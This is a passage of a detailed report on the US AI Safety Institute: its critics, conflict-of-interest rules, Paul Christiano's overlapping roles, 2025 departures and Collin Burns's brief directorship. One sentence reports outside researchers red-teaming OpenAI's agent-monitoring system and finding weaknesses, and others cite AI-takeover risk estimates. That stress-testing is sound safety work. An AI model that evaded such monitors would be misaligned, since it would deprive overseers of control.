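Other critics objected more to the subject than to the method. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that NIST would gain nothing from studying "doomsday scenarios". In her view, talk of AI safety "takes people out of the picture" instead of focusing on what they do with the technology. VentureBeat reported that critics thought the movement neglected bias, misinformation, high-risk applications and traditional cybersecurity.

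Cybersecurity, one item on that list, became one of the institute's main areas of testing. On bias, the institute's agreement with members of its research consortium encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behavior in models until March 2025, according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*. The version sent out that month dropped "AI fairness", "AI safety" and "responsible AI", and asked members to work on "reducing ideological bias". The institute was therefore still asking for research on discrimination almost a year after Christiano's appointment, and it dropped the request after a change of president.

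An invitation to consortium members takes little effort, though, and doesn't show how the institute's own employees spent their time. Christiano's duties covered only national security, so Bender was right that his part of the institute would not study discrimination. But she blamed Biden's executive order, which she thought had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios", and saw the appointment as a result. Kaushik also started from the order but drew the opposite conclusion. Both were saying that the White House had set the agenda before Christiano arrived. If so, a different head of AI safety would have had much the same list of tests.

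By February 2025, when the institute's staff were expecting layoffs, its defenders included Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. She told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would undermine efforts to make AI tools "safe and effective". Her support does not settle Bender's complaint, but it is some evidence that people outside the movement found the institute's work useful.

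### Qualifications and speed

Kaushik mainly argued that the executive order asked NIST and the institute to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for those tasks. Christiano was qualified for half of the work, since few people in 2024 had more experience in training language models or designing tests for them. But nothing in his published career suggests knowledge of pathogens or nerve agents, which a tester needs to tell whether a model's answer would help an attacker. The institute has since advertised for biosecurity experts and structural biologists alongside AI researchers, which suggests that it came to see the two kinds of expertise as separate jobs.

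Kaushik defended the rushed hiring on X, writing that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon" because the order's deadlines required one. The rules partly support this, because the personnel office had opened faster routes for AI jobs in December 2023, and speed alone would not have been improper. But the department never published which route it used for Christiano, and a fast process can still be unfair if a secretary has picked the winner in advance. VentureBeat's unsourced and still unproven remark about Raimondo therefore matters more than the complaint about haste.

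His critics also had reason to ask whether he would use the post to slow the industry down. His public position was more moderate than the label "doomer" suggests. He had argued for responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits in advance to specific protections as its models become more capable and pauses if it can't put them in place. He thought good policies of this kind could greatly reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and that regulation would also be needed. He did not think a pause was necessary at the time, and wrote that it was "defensible" to continue AI development with a good enough plan for detecting and responding to rising risk. That view makes testing very important, so he had reason to want tests that worked. He had also written that underestimating what models can do was a much larger danger than causing an accident while testing them, which would incline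 him toward more aggressive tests.

### Ties to industry

In July 2024 Senator Cruz objected to Christiano on nearly opposite grounds. In a letter to Raimondo, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that some officials carrying out the executive order were "closely tied to the companies that already dominate the industry" and might be receiving AI companies' confidential data. His first example was Christiano, because he had worked at OpenAI. Cruz incorrectly called him the head of the institute.

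Cruz brought up effective altruism separately. Citing a newspaper report, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He did not claim that Christiano was one of them. He argued that large technology companies were using such placements to shape policy in their favor and burden smaller competitors with regulation.

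The two criticisms are hard to reconcile. VentureBeat reported a fear that Christiano was so worried about AI that he would bias the science against it, while Cruz feared that officials would skew policy in favor of OpenAI and its peers. Someone could believe both if they thought the leading companies welcome alarm about AI because it brings rules that only they can afford to follow, and Politico had found researchers who suspected something similar. But that argument needs evidence that the institute's tests favored the leading companies, and Cruz offered none in his letter.

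Cruz asked for the name, title, office and written agreement of everyone working at the department on loan from another organization or as a special government employee, and for a count of everyone the department had hired for AI work since October 2023. He set a deadline of July 15, 2024. The information would have been useful because the budget documents did not give these figures, and agencies do not have to report their loans of staff to the federal personnel office.

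## Overlapping roles and the conflict-of-interest rules

Federal law allows officials to have the kind of industry ties that Senator Cruz complained about, but it limits the work they may do. Officials must usually recuse themselves from decisions that affect their outside interests. Christiano is the institute's best example of overlapping roles. He founded ARC, the nonprofit where METR began, and later led the institute's technical work. By September 2026 he was advising the institute, running ARC and sitting on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

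### What the rules forbid

The strictest rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. Federal employees violate it if they take a personal and substantial part, even just by giving advice, in a government matter that they know will affect their own finances. The same rule applies if they know the matter will affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, any organization they serve as an officer, director, trustee or employee, or any organization with which they are negotiating a job. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

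Section 208 covers only "particular matters". The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the executive branch's ethics regulations, applies the term to matters that focus on specific people or on a distinct group, such as one industry. Testing one company's model qualifies. Guidance for the few companies that build frontier models probably does too, if it would affect their finances directly and predictably.

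An employee with a conflict can sell the asset, recuse or ask the agency for a waiver. OGE also exempts small holdings, including up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in a company that is a party to the matter. That exemption doesn't cover shares that a recruit kept in OpenAI or Anthropic while they were private companies.

A second rule, in OGE's standards of conduct, covers the appearance of bias even when no money is at stake. For a year after leaving an employer, or a post as a director, trustee or consultant, employees should stay out of matters in which that organization is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can still authorize the work if its need for the employee outweighs that concern. The rule covers only matters between specific parties, such as a contract, a grant or a testing agreement, and not general guidance. The recusal lasts two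 years if the former employer decided to pay the employee more than $10,000 extra after learning of the government job.

Employees may hold outside posts, but not one that would require them to recuse themselves from matters so central to their government job that they could no longer do it properly. Sections 203 and 205 of Title 18 restrict them from representing anyone else before the government, and section 209 bars outside pay for their government work. The duty to recuse starts before an outside post does, because OGE treats talks about a future directorship as seeking employment. The employee must stay out of matters affecting the organization while the talks continue.

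Section 207 permanently bars former employees from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific case they worked on. The ban lasts two years for cases that were under their responsibility in their final year but that they did not work on. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year. These rules don't prevent someone from taking a job with a company they dealt with, so Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, was free to join Anthropic. A former official can usually advise a new employer behind the scenes, as long as they don't use confidential government information.

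### Part-time advisers

Congress relaxed several of these rules for the part-time advisers known as special government employees. Otherwise few outside experts could afford to help.

| Rule | Full-time employee | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208, financial interests | Applies | Applies in the same way |
| Sections 203 and 205, representing others | Cover most matters in which the government has an interest | Cover specific cases the adviser worked on and, after more than 60 days' service in a year, any specific case pending in the department |
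| Section 209, outside pay for government work | Applies | Does not apply |
| Section 207, one-year ban on lobbying the old agency | Applies to senior officials | Applies to senior advisers who served at least 60 days in their last year |

Christiano has described himself as a special government employee who works one day a week at the institute. That comes to about 52 days a year, under the 60-day threshold in both rules, but Section 208 still applies to him in full.

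### Who checks

Identifying conflicts starts with the employee, because nobody else knows all of their interests. New staff in posts that raise conflict questions report their finances, and the department's ethics lawyers review the reports and advise on recusal. Anyone can request a copy of a senior official's report, but less senior staff and most part-time advisers file confidentially. To recuse, an employee usually tells their supervisor and stays out of the matter. The rules generally don't require a written statement.

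The Office of Government Ethics reviews how agencies run their ethics programs but doesn't investigate individuals. The department's inspector general does that, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. An outsider therefore often can't find out whether an official has recused themselves from a matter, let alone whether they have kept to the recusal.

### Christiano's outside ties in 2024

Cruz objected to Christiano because of his past job at OpenAI, which the rules treated as the least important of his ties. Christiano had left in 2021, long before the one-year period. In a LessWrong comment under his post *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still holds none.

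Christiano's tie to Anthropic was much more recent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the first five trustees of a body that would in time elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was also one of the five. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice reproduced in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the institute.

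His resignation removed the section 208 problem, but the one-year rule on appearances still applied. The institute announced a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, well within that year. The trust is legally separate from the company, so ethics officials would have had to decide whether the rule extended to Anthropic and, if so, whether to authorize him to work on its models. Any decision they made isn't publicly known.

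### METR's comments on the drafts

On June 2, 2024, less than seven weeks after the department announced Christiano's appointment, the evaluation group he had started, METR, commented on NIST's draft "generative AI profile", a supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. On September 8, METR commented on the institute's draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advised developers on how to keep powerful models from helping people do harm. It asked for fuller guidance on robust safeguards and on capability elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance.

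In October 2024, METR also urged the Bureau of Industry and Security, another Commerce Department agency, to refer to the institute's draft in a planned rule on what AI developers must report (*Response to Bureau of Industry and Security Proposed Reporting Requirements*, 2024). That would have tied voluntary guidance to a mandatory rule.

METR commented through the same public process as everyone else. NIST lists other comments on the generative AI profile that arrived the same day as METR's, including those from Amazon, the American Bankers Association and the evaluator Apollo Research. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit, commented on the misuse draft on September 9. So did Stanford scholars, in Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment* (2024). Stanford had a closer formal tie to the institute than METR, since Rob Reich was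 advising it while on leave from the university.

The rules probably didn't require Christiano to stay away from METR's letters. A request for comments on general guidance isn't a case between specific parties, so the one-year rule wouldn't apply. Section 208 would have mattered only if he was still on METR's board, because guidance asking for more outside testing could bring evaluators like METR more work. METR lists him as a former technical adviser and board member who is "no longer affiliated" with it, but gives no date for his departure.

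The letters show only what METR asked for in public, not whether its staff also discussed the drafts with Christiano or who at the institute decided which suggestions to accept. The final text would look the same if an official had adopted METR's suggestions on their merits.

### From technical lead back to ARC

Christiano later took a smaller role at the institute and returned to ARC. The exact dates of these changes are not public, but archived web pages narrow them down.

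| Role | What the dates show | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical lead at the institute | Still in the role after the June 2025 renaming | His own website |
| Technical adviser to the institute | Began by June 2026 | MATS profile |
| Executive director of ARC | Began by July 2026; not yet on a June profile | His own website; MATS profile |
| Director of the OpenAI Foundation | Joined in September 2026 | Foundation announcement |

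Christiano moved from technical lead to adviser between June 2025 and June 2026. He wrote on his website that he had been technical lead at both the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI, so he still held that post after the institute was renamed. By June 2026 MATS listed him as a technical adviser. NIST's page *Paul Christiano (Fed)* doesn't narrow the date, because a November 2025 copy still had his 2024 title and the institute's old name.

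The June profile also described running the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as a past role, but by July his website named him as its executive director. He probably returned around the middle of 2026, though profiles can be out of date. By September ARC listed him as executive director, president and one of three board members. These roles brought ARC's finances within section 208 for as long as he advised the institute. He would have had to stay out of any grant or contract between ARC and the institute, and perhaps out of broader decisions that affected ARC's funding.

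### The OpenAI Foundation

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He would also be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The announcement described him as a current senior technical adviser to the institute. A footnote said that as an adviser he would recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

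Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* differed from the Foundation's announcement by putting Christiano on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, and by referring to his government role in the past tense. The announcement is the better source on both points, since an observer attends meetings but isn't a director, and the recusal makes sense only if he was keeping the government post. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, published by Business Standard, matches the Foundation's account. The mistake about the boards was easy to make because, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, nine people already sat on both, and only the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, had an arrangement like Christiano's.

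Another commenter quoted the Foundation's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, under which the committee, unlike the institute, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models". The committee can do so even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Some commenters doubted that it would use this power against the company's wishes, but Christiano now has more formal influence over a release at OpenAI than he had at the institute.

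### What an adviser recused from evaluations can do

The Foundation didn't explain why the recusal covers evaluations of every company's models, but Section 208 is a likely reason. Christiano is a director of the Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, and the law treats the Foundation's financial interests as his own. A poor result for a rival's model could help OpenAI, and a new testing method could raise or lower the cost of its releases. His work could still have affected OpenAI in these ways if he had recused himself only from tests of its models.

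The wider recusal takes away most of his old job. It clearly ends his work designing and running tests, and probably his advice on how to conduct them, although the Foundation didn't say whether "model evaluations" includes designing methods or only testing particular models.

He could still advise on how to make models safer, as long as the work didn't concern OpenAI. Even then he would need to be careful, because guidance on safeguards for frontier developers affects OpenAI and its competitors. He could also explain alignment problems to officials, comment on a research plan or suggest what skills the institute should hire for. This work could be useful for one day a week, but little of it depends on his experience as a tester.

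A technical lead could hardly have accepted this recusal, because OGE's rules bar outside posts that prevent an employee from performing the central duties of the job. A part-time adviser's duties are easier to rewrite, so his earlier move to an advisory role made the board seat possible. No evidence shows that he moved for that reason.

It is unclear whether he still advises the institute. The Foundation's September announcement is the latest good evidence that he does. In November, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed a Business Insider story about a speech he gave in Toronto. *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* listed his posts at ARC and the Foundation but none at the institute. News reports often leave out part-time jobs, so this is only weak evidence that he had left.

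The footnote is the main public disclosure about how Christiano keeps his roles apart, and it came from OpenAI's side. The Foundation didn't name the ethics official who approved the arrangement, if one did, or say when the recusal began. Under OGE's rules, it should have begun when talks about the board seat did. The footnote covers only his government work, not what he must do at the Foundation when the committee discusses a test the institute ran or confidential information he learned there. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives his reasons for joining and does not mention the institute.

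### How independent the field can be

Supporters of dual roles argue that few people know how to test a frontier model and that several bodies need them at once. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, so it needs someone who can tell a convincing safety test from a poor one. Christiano also joined with reservations about the company. On September 9 he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He personally estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also urged the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which implies that his presence on the board shouldn't reassure anyone.

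Christiano's critics on LessWrong worried more about what he would feel free to say than about his opinions. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley workspace for AI safety researchers where Christiano's ideas are influential. This critic thought that joining OpenAI's board committed Christiano to not speaking frankly about AI companies. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and speak less freely in public while others stay independent. A third asked why the field should accept having to choose between the two.

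The critics gained some support from a further exchange, in which Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement when he left and had not discussed this publicly. Commenters said the agreement barred former staff from criticizing the company, though he disputed one commenter's account of its legal and practical effects. Because he held no shares, a financial disclosure report would not necessarily have revealed such a restriction. Yet the public has an interest in knowing whether an official who tests a company's models has promised not to disparage it. Christiano has continued to speak bluntly since joining the board. In Toronto, according to Antena 3, he said there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years.

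The problem extends beyond Christiano. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who would have access to some of its internal systems. One was METR, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The committee overseeing the company's safety therefore includes a former director of one of the groups now assessing it. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and Christiano are two of ARC's three board members.

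That report shows that people with close ties can still publish unwelcome findings. But OpenAI controls much of what outsiders can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

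Federal ethics rules don't cover these arrangements between private organizations. Even inside government, they address whether one person has an interest in one decision. They can keep Christiano out of a test of OpenAI's model, but they can't provide a replacement without ties to the same small group. That gives the institute less reason to share experts. OpenAI can use Christiano's judgment on its most important safety decisions, while the institute has lost his help with the tests it hired him to run.

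## Departures around the 2025 reorganization

Christiano was still the institute's technical lead when the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. By then at least three of the seven people who had led it with him in 2024 had left: Rob Reich, Elham Tabassi and Elizabeth Kelly. All three had gone or announced a new job before February 19, when the press first reported a plan to dismiss hundreds of NIST employees, so neither that plan nor the June reorganization explains their exits well. The change of president may have mattered more, and it played some part in Reich's departure.

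### The first weeks of 2025

Reich left first, on January 17, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk from that March, Reich (2025) said that Stanford had lent him to the government, which the Commerce Department's announcement had not made clear. He joked that one of his main qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything", which helped because the institute ran on what he called "couch change" from the department's budget. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*, a university program for public service also supported his leave.

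Reich said he had seriously considered staying, but he was using up a sabbatical and wanted to finish other projects before returning to Stanford full time in September. He also said he had been uncertain in January about what would happen to the institute. He chose to leave after about nine months of a possible two years. He is the only one of the 2024 leaders whose reasons for leaving are on record in any detail.

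Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order on January 20 left the institute in place (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*), but it may have unsettled some staff. Anyone on a temporary appointment to help carry out the order now had a job tied to a repealed policy. It is unclear how many people, if any, held such appointments.

Ten days later, on January 30, the Washington think tank Brookings announced that Tabassi would direct its work on AI and emerging technology from March 10 (Brookings, 2025). Think tanks seldom fill a senior post in ten days, so she had probably been talking to Brookings before Trump took office. The announcement gave no reason for her leaving NIST after more than 25 years in the civil service.

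It is also unclear when Tabassi left the institute. She had been its chief technology officer, but the Brookings release doesn't mention the institute, and her later Brookings staff profile, *Elham Tabassi*, lists her last NIST post as the agency's chief AI adviser. In his March talk, Reich called Christiano the chief technology officer. He may have misremembered the title, or Tabassi may have returned to another part of NIST some time before she left the government.

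Kelly announced on LinkedIn that February 5 would be her last day. She wrote that the institute's future was "bright" and its mission "vital", according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. Reuters gave no reason for her exit, and she did not respond to its request for comment. Meyer quoted another part of the post, in which Kelly said the staff had more technical skill and subject expertise than any other group in the federal government. Directors often write such praise when they leave, whether or not they wanted to go, so the post does not show whether she left by choice.

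A political explanation is plausible in Kelly's case, because she had helped write the order that Trump had just revoked, and new administrations often replace their predecessors' policy officials. But Reich, who had worked under her, said that to the best of his knowledge she left voluntarily, and no source reports that anyone pushed her out.

### The Paris summit

Two days after Kelly left, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the institute's technical staff would not attend the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, and the White House science office sent two senior officials.

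Reuters, citing two people close to Washington's plans and a third who knew of them, reported that the administration had canceled trips by officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including the institute's representatives. Axios later wrote that the institute's employees had not been invited, but according to Reuters' more detailed account, they had been going until the trip was canceled.

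Many observers took the absence of the institute and Homeland Security from the summit as a snub, and Vance's speech encouraged that interpretation. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development. Reuters' sources, however, thought the absence probably reflected a Commerce Department still in transition after the inauguration. That would explain why the institute was absent, since it had no director that week and its department had no confirmed secretary, but not why Homeland Security was. A small delegation run from the White House would explain both.

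The absence also had practical consequences. The institute had helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco the previous November, with ten founding members and the United States as chair. The network expected to be present in Paris, and Reuters' sources said the American delegates could join its discussions, so the people representing the United States there would not have been those who ran its tests.

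### A plan to dismiss 497 people

On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the program that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. NIST had about 3,400 employees, so the plan would have removed roughly one in seven. Axios concluded that the AI Safety Institute was "gutted" but did not say how many of its staff would be dismissed.

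The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500. Its anonymous sources said that some employees had already received verbal notice, but some of the sources said the government had not yet decided how far the cuts would go. Later coverage tended to omit that qualification. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that Trump had "announced plans" to dismiss the 497. The original reports relied on unnamed people, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered Meyer's questions by the following day.

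The institute was unusually exposed because the plan selected people who were still on probation. An established laboratory has only a few such people at any time, but the institute had brought in its first leaders in February 2024 and most of its staff after that, so almost everyone it had hired from outside the government was still in their first year. Reich recalled that 20 to 25 people attended a team retreat in the summer of 2024, when the institute was hiring many of them. A cut that would have only reduced staff in the rest of NIST could have emptied the institute without anyone having decided to close it.

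Michigan Public's *National Science Foundation fires roughly 10% of its workforce* (2025) noted that agencies must still have a cause for dismissing probationary staff. In practice this gave NIST's staff little comfort, because the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had fired about a tenth of its workforce the day before the NIST plan became public. Its notices to probationary employees cited their performance.

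Two further rules could have widened the group at risk. The first concerned the excepted service, which consists of federal jobs outside the ordinary competitive system. According to a letter from Representative Don Beyer, reported by the American Institute of Physics, the federal personnel office asserted in a January 20 directive that excepted-service employees must serve two years of probation, and the National Science Foundation reclassified some of its staff as a result. If NIST had read the directive the same way, everyone the institute had hired into the excepted service since its founding would have counted as probationary.

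The second rule affected people who had changed jobs inside the government. Michigan Public found that some probationary employees at the science foundation were existing government employees who had recently transferred or been promoted. Conrad Stosz, the head of policy, had left the White House budget office only in August 2024, so his earlier service might not have protected him.

Tabassi's long service would have protected her from a cut of this kind. Reich and Adam Russell would also have been safe because they were on loan from their universities, though the government could end those loans on short notice. The plan mainly threatened the engineers and scientists the institute had recruited from outside. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) made this point on the day of the reports, stating that most NIST experts on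 catastrophic AI risk "have only recently left the private sector". The center, which lobbied for stricter AI rules, gave no numbers. Its description fits the technical staff better than the 2024 leadership, most of whom had come from government.

It is less clear whether the administration was aiming at AI safety. A separate Axios article reported that it was "targeting" the institute, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether this was because of the institute's work or because its staff were easy to fire. The heavy cuts planned for CHIPS for America support the second explanation, since that semiconductor program also employed many new people but had nothing to do with AI safety. But both were Biden administration projects, so the cuts could still have been political. Jim Secreto, who had been deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, told Axios that even a secretary who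 wanted a different policy would do best to keep and expand the technical staff.

### The dismissals of March 3

NIST's actual cuts were much smaller than the plan. On Monday, March 3, it dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom worked on CHIPS. Axios (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) both reported these numbers from unnamed sources. The 73 are about 15% of the 497. Neither outlet said that any of the dismissed employees worked at the institute.

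If the figures are right, at most 31 of the 73 dismissed employees could have come from the institute, and only if everyone outside the CHIPS program worked there. Axios also reported that the dismissals included no technical staff. If that applies to all 73, the institute kept its testers, and any loss would have been among administrative or policy employees. But Axios may have been referring only to the CHIPS offices. Nextgov also wrote that NIST had hired the other 42 under the CHIPS Act, which gave it special authority to hire scientists and engineers, so some of them may have been technical staff.

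Reich's talk is the best evidence about the institute itself. On March 11, eight days after the dismissals, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, the great majority of the people hired under Biden were still there. He worried that a blunt cut to probationary staff might "unintentionally disembowel" the institute but said that this "has not yet happened". Besides Kelly's, he knew of a few departures, all voluntary. He had been out of the office for almost two months, so his information was secondhand. But he had no obvious reason to play down the damage, and he knew the team well enough to have heard about mass firings.

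The reports suggest that NIST dismissed few people at the institute in this round, and perhaps none. No official count is known. Axios' February statement that the cuts had gutted the institute was wrong about what happened, although it may have been a fair account of what the sources expected.

It is less clear why NIST dismissed far fewer people than planned. In the meantime, a federal court in California ruled that the personnel office lacked the authority to order agencies to fire people, and the office revised its guidance to say that it was not requiring dismissals. The ruling named other agencies, and NIST still went ahead with some dismissals. One dismissed employee complained that NIST seemed to think the ruling did not apply to it. Axios reported that NIST kept some CHIPS staff because the program was still paying out money to companies. The ruling, ongoing work and a change of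 mind in the department could all have contributed.

Employees who spent nearly two weeks expecting to lose their jobs had reason to consider other work, even if the layoffs never happened, and Axios noted that the private sector was eager to hire people with their skills. Some of Reich's "few other people" may have left for this reason, but he did not name them and said only that they went to take up other opportunities.

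### What changed in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name in June, about three and a half months after taking office. At his confirmation hearing in January, he had praised NIST's scientists and called for a "light-touch model" in AI, based on standards that other countries would choose to follow. The reorganization's emphasis on voluntary testing and resisting foreign regulation fits that position closely.

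The new name had less to do with staff than it might appear. In February, before the reports of mass dismissals, Representative Jay Obernolte said he would reintroduce a bill to call the office the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. He wanted the institute to become permanent, so at least one Republican saw dropping "safety" from the title as compatible with keeping its staff. A former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word might do little harm in the short term, but worried that the government would lose sight of what the most powerful models could do.

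In slides dated June 10, Burkhardt mentioned no dismissals, transfers or new positions at the institute, but said it would work regularly with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which ran its own AI programs. The reorganization did not end Christiano's job. Its clearest effect on personnel was the elimination of Reich's civil society role, which was already vacant because he had left almost five months earlier.

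Reich had expected something like this. In March he noted that Britain had just renamed its own institute, replacing "safety" with "security", and said that as far as he could tell the difference was branding. Meyer reported that the British government had also said its institute would stop working on bias and disinformation, so a change of name can narrow an office's work even when its staff stay.

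### Where the 2024 leaders went

The table covers the eight people who led the institute in 2024. It lists how each appointment ended separately from the person's next employer, because someone who joins an AI company has not necessarily left in protest, and someone who returns to a university may have been on loan from it.

| Person | When they left | How the appointment ended | Next employer | Source |
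|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Reich | January 17, 2025 | Ended a university loan early, by choice | Stanford University | His own talk |
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 5, 2025 | Departure by her own announcement; no reason reported | Anthropic, an AI company | Press report of her LinkedIn post; Concordia biography |
| Elham Tabassi | Left NIST by March 10, 2025 | Took another job; no reason given | Brookings, a think tank | Brookings announcement |
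| Adam Russell | Date not established | End of a university loan; no reason given | University of Southern California, then a loan to the National Science Foundation | University biography |
| Conrad Stosz | Date not established | Not established | Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems | Transluce fundraising page |
| Paul Christiano | Stayed past June 2025, later a part-time adviser | Change of role | ARC, then also the OpenAI Foundation | His own website; Foundation announcement |
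| Mara Quintero Campbell | Not established | Not established | Not established | |
| Mark Latonero | Not established | Not established | Not established | |

There is no evidence that the government dismissed any of the eight. The table can't show that everyone else resigned freely, because the later careers of Campbell and Latonero are untraced and Stosz's departure has no public explanation.

Kelly joined Anthropic, which had agreed during her leadership of the institute to let it test the company's models before release. Anthropic therefore hired someone who knew how the government's side of that arrangement worked. Concordia's biography of Kelly lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments and describes her task as ensuring that AI "benefits all humanity". The title suggests work on how people use Anthropic's models, with no obvious connection to testing them. The biography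 doesn't say when she started, and it is unclear when she first discussed a job with the company.

Russell's departure may have been the ordinary end of a loan, since he has moved between universities and government several times. According to *Adam Russell*, a biography from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), he came to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and later directed ISI's AI division. He then went on loan to the National Science Foundation, where he leads the X-Labs initiative. He had also been on loan earlier, while at the University of Maryland, when he helped launch a federal agency for health research. It would be a mistake to count him among the people whom the 2025 changes drove out, at least without knowing when he left.

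Stosz is the only one of the eight known to have moved from the institute's staff to a nonprofit in the evaluation field. A funding appeal from Transluce on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, lists him as the nonprofit's head of governance, so he stayed in policy. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, runs an academic AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. Stosz also coauthored, with many others, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

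An unconfirmed account says that Stosz served as the institute's acting director after Kelly. This is possible, since the head of policy would be a natural stand-in, but no known official document confirms it. For now, the safest description of his role is head of policy, as MeriTalk reported in 2024.

Technical staff are harder to trace. Besides Christiano, Reich named one, Tony Wang, who joined around mid-2024. Reich apparently described him as an affiliate of FAR.AI, the AI safety organization that published the talk. Wang is a rare documented case of someone below the leadership coming from nonprofit research. It is unclear whether he stayed through the reorganization.

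Of the five leaders who left and whose next employers are known, one went to an AI company, one to a nonprofit that studies AI systems, one to a think tank and two back to universities. These moves don't suggest that AI companies or nonprofit evaluators hired away most of the institute's staff in 2025. In the early departures, the institute lost its director, its best-known standards expert and its link to civil society. The person who designed its tests stayed and, according to Reich, so did most of the people who ran them.

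## How directors were chosen and removed in 2026

The institute had no named director for fourteen months after Elizabeth Kelly left, and then had two, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, in three months. Arvind Raman has filled in since July, while White House officials have taken a growing part in directing the institute's senior staff. Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials, and the two main accounts of Burns's removal differ on who decided it.

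### Collin Burns's research

Burns was the institute's first named director with a background in AI research. Much of his work is about how to supervise an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. At the University of California, Berkeley, he was lead author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which introduced a method for telling true answers from false ones. The method pairs a question with each of two opposite answers and searches the model's internal activity, rather than its answers, for a pattern that marks one as true and the other as false. It used no human-labeled examples and was right slightly more often than the models' own answers.

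At OpenAI, Burns was lead author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from 2023. Nobody can yet study people supervising a system smarter than they are, so the team used a small model in place of the human. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels, which included mistakes, and the larger model usually outperformed the small one. In one setup, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, though the approach worked much less well for training the models that score chatbot answers. At Anthropic, he coauthored *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on training a model with labels it generates itself.

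Burns also had some experience with measurement, having coauthored *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a 2020 paper that introduced a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Developers used the exam for years to compare their models. None of these papers deals with cyberattacks or weapons, the institute's main testing areas, but Burns knew far more about testing language models than most people the government could have hired.

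### Two accounts of his removal

The Washington Post published the more detailed account, which Slashdot excerpted in *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Burns started work on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, when officials asked him to resign in the afternoon. The dates of the coverage suggest this was April 23. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic. One added that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had the job.

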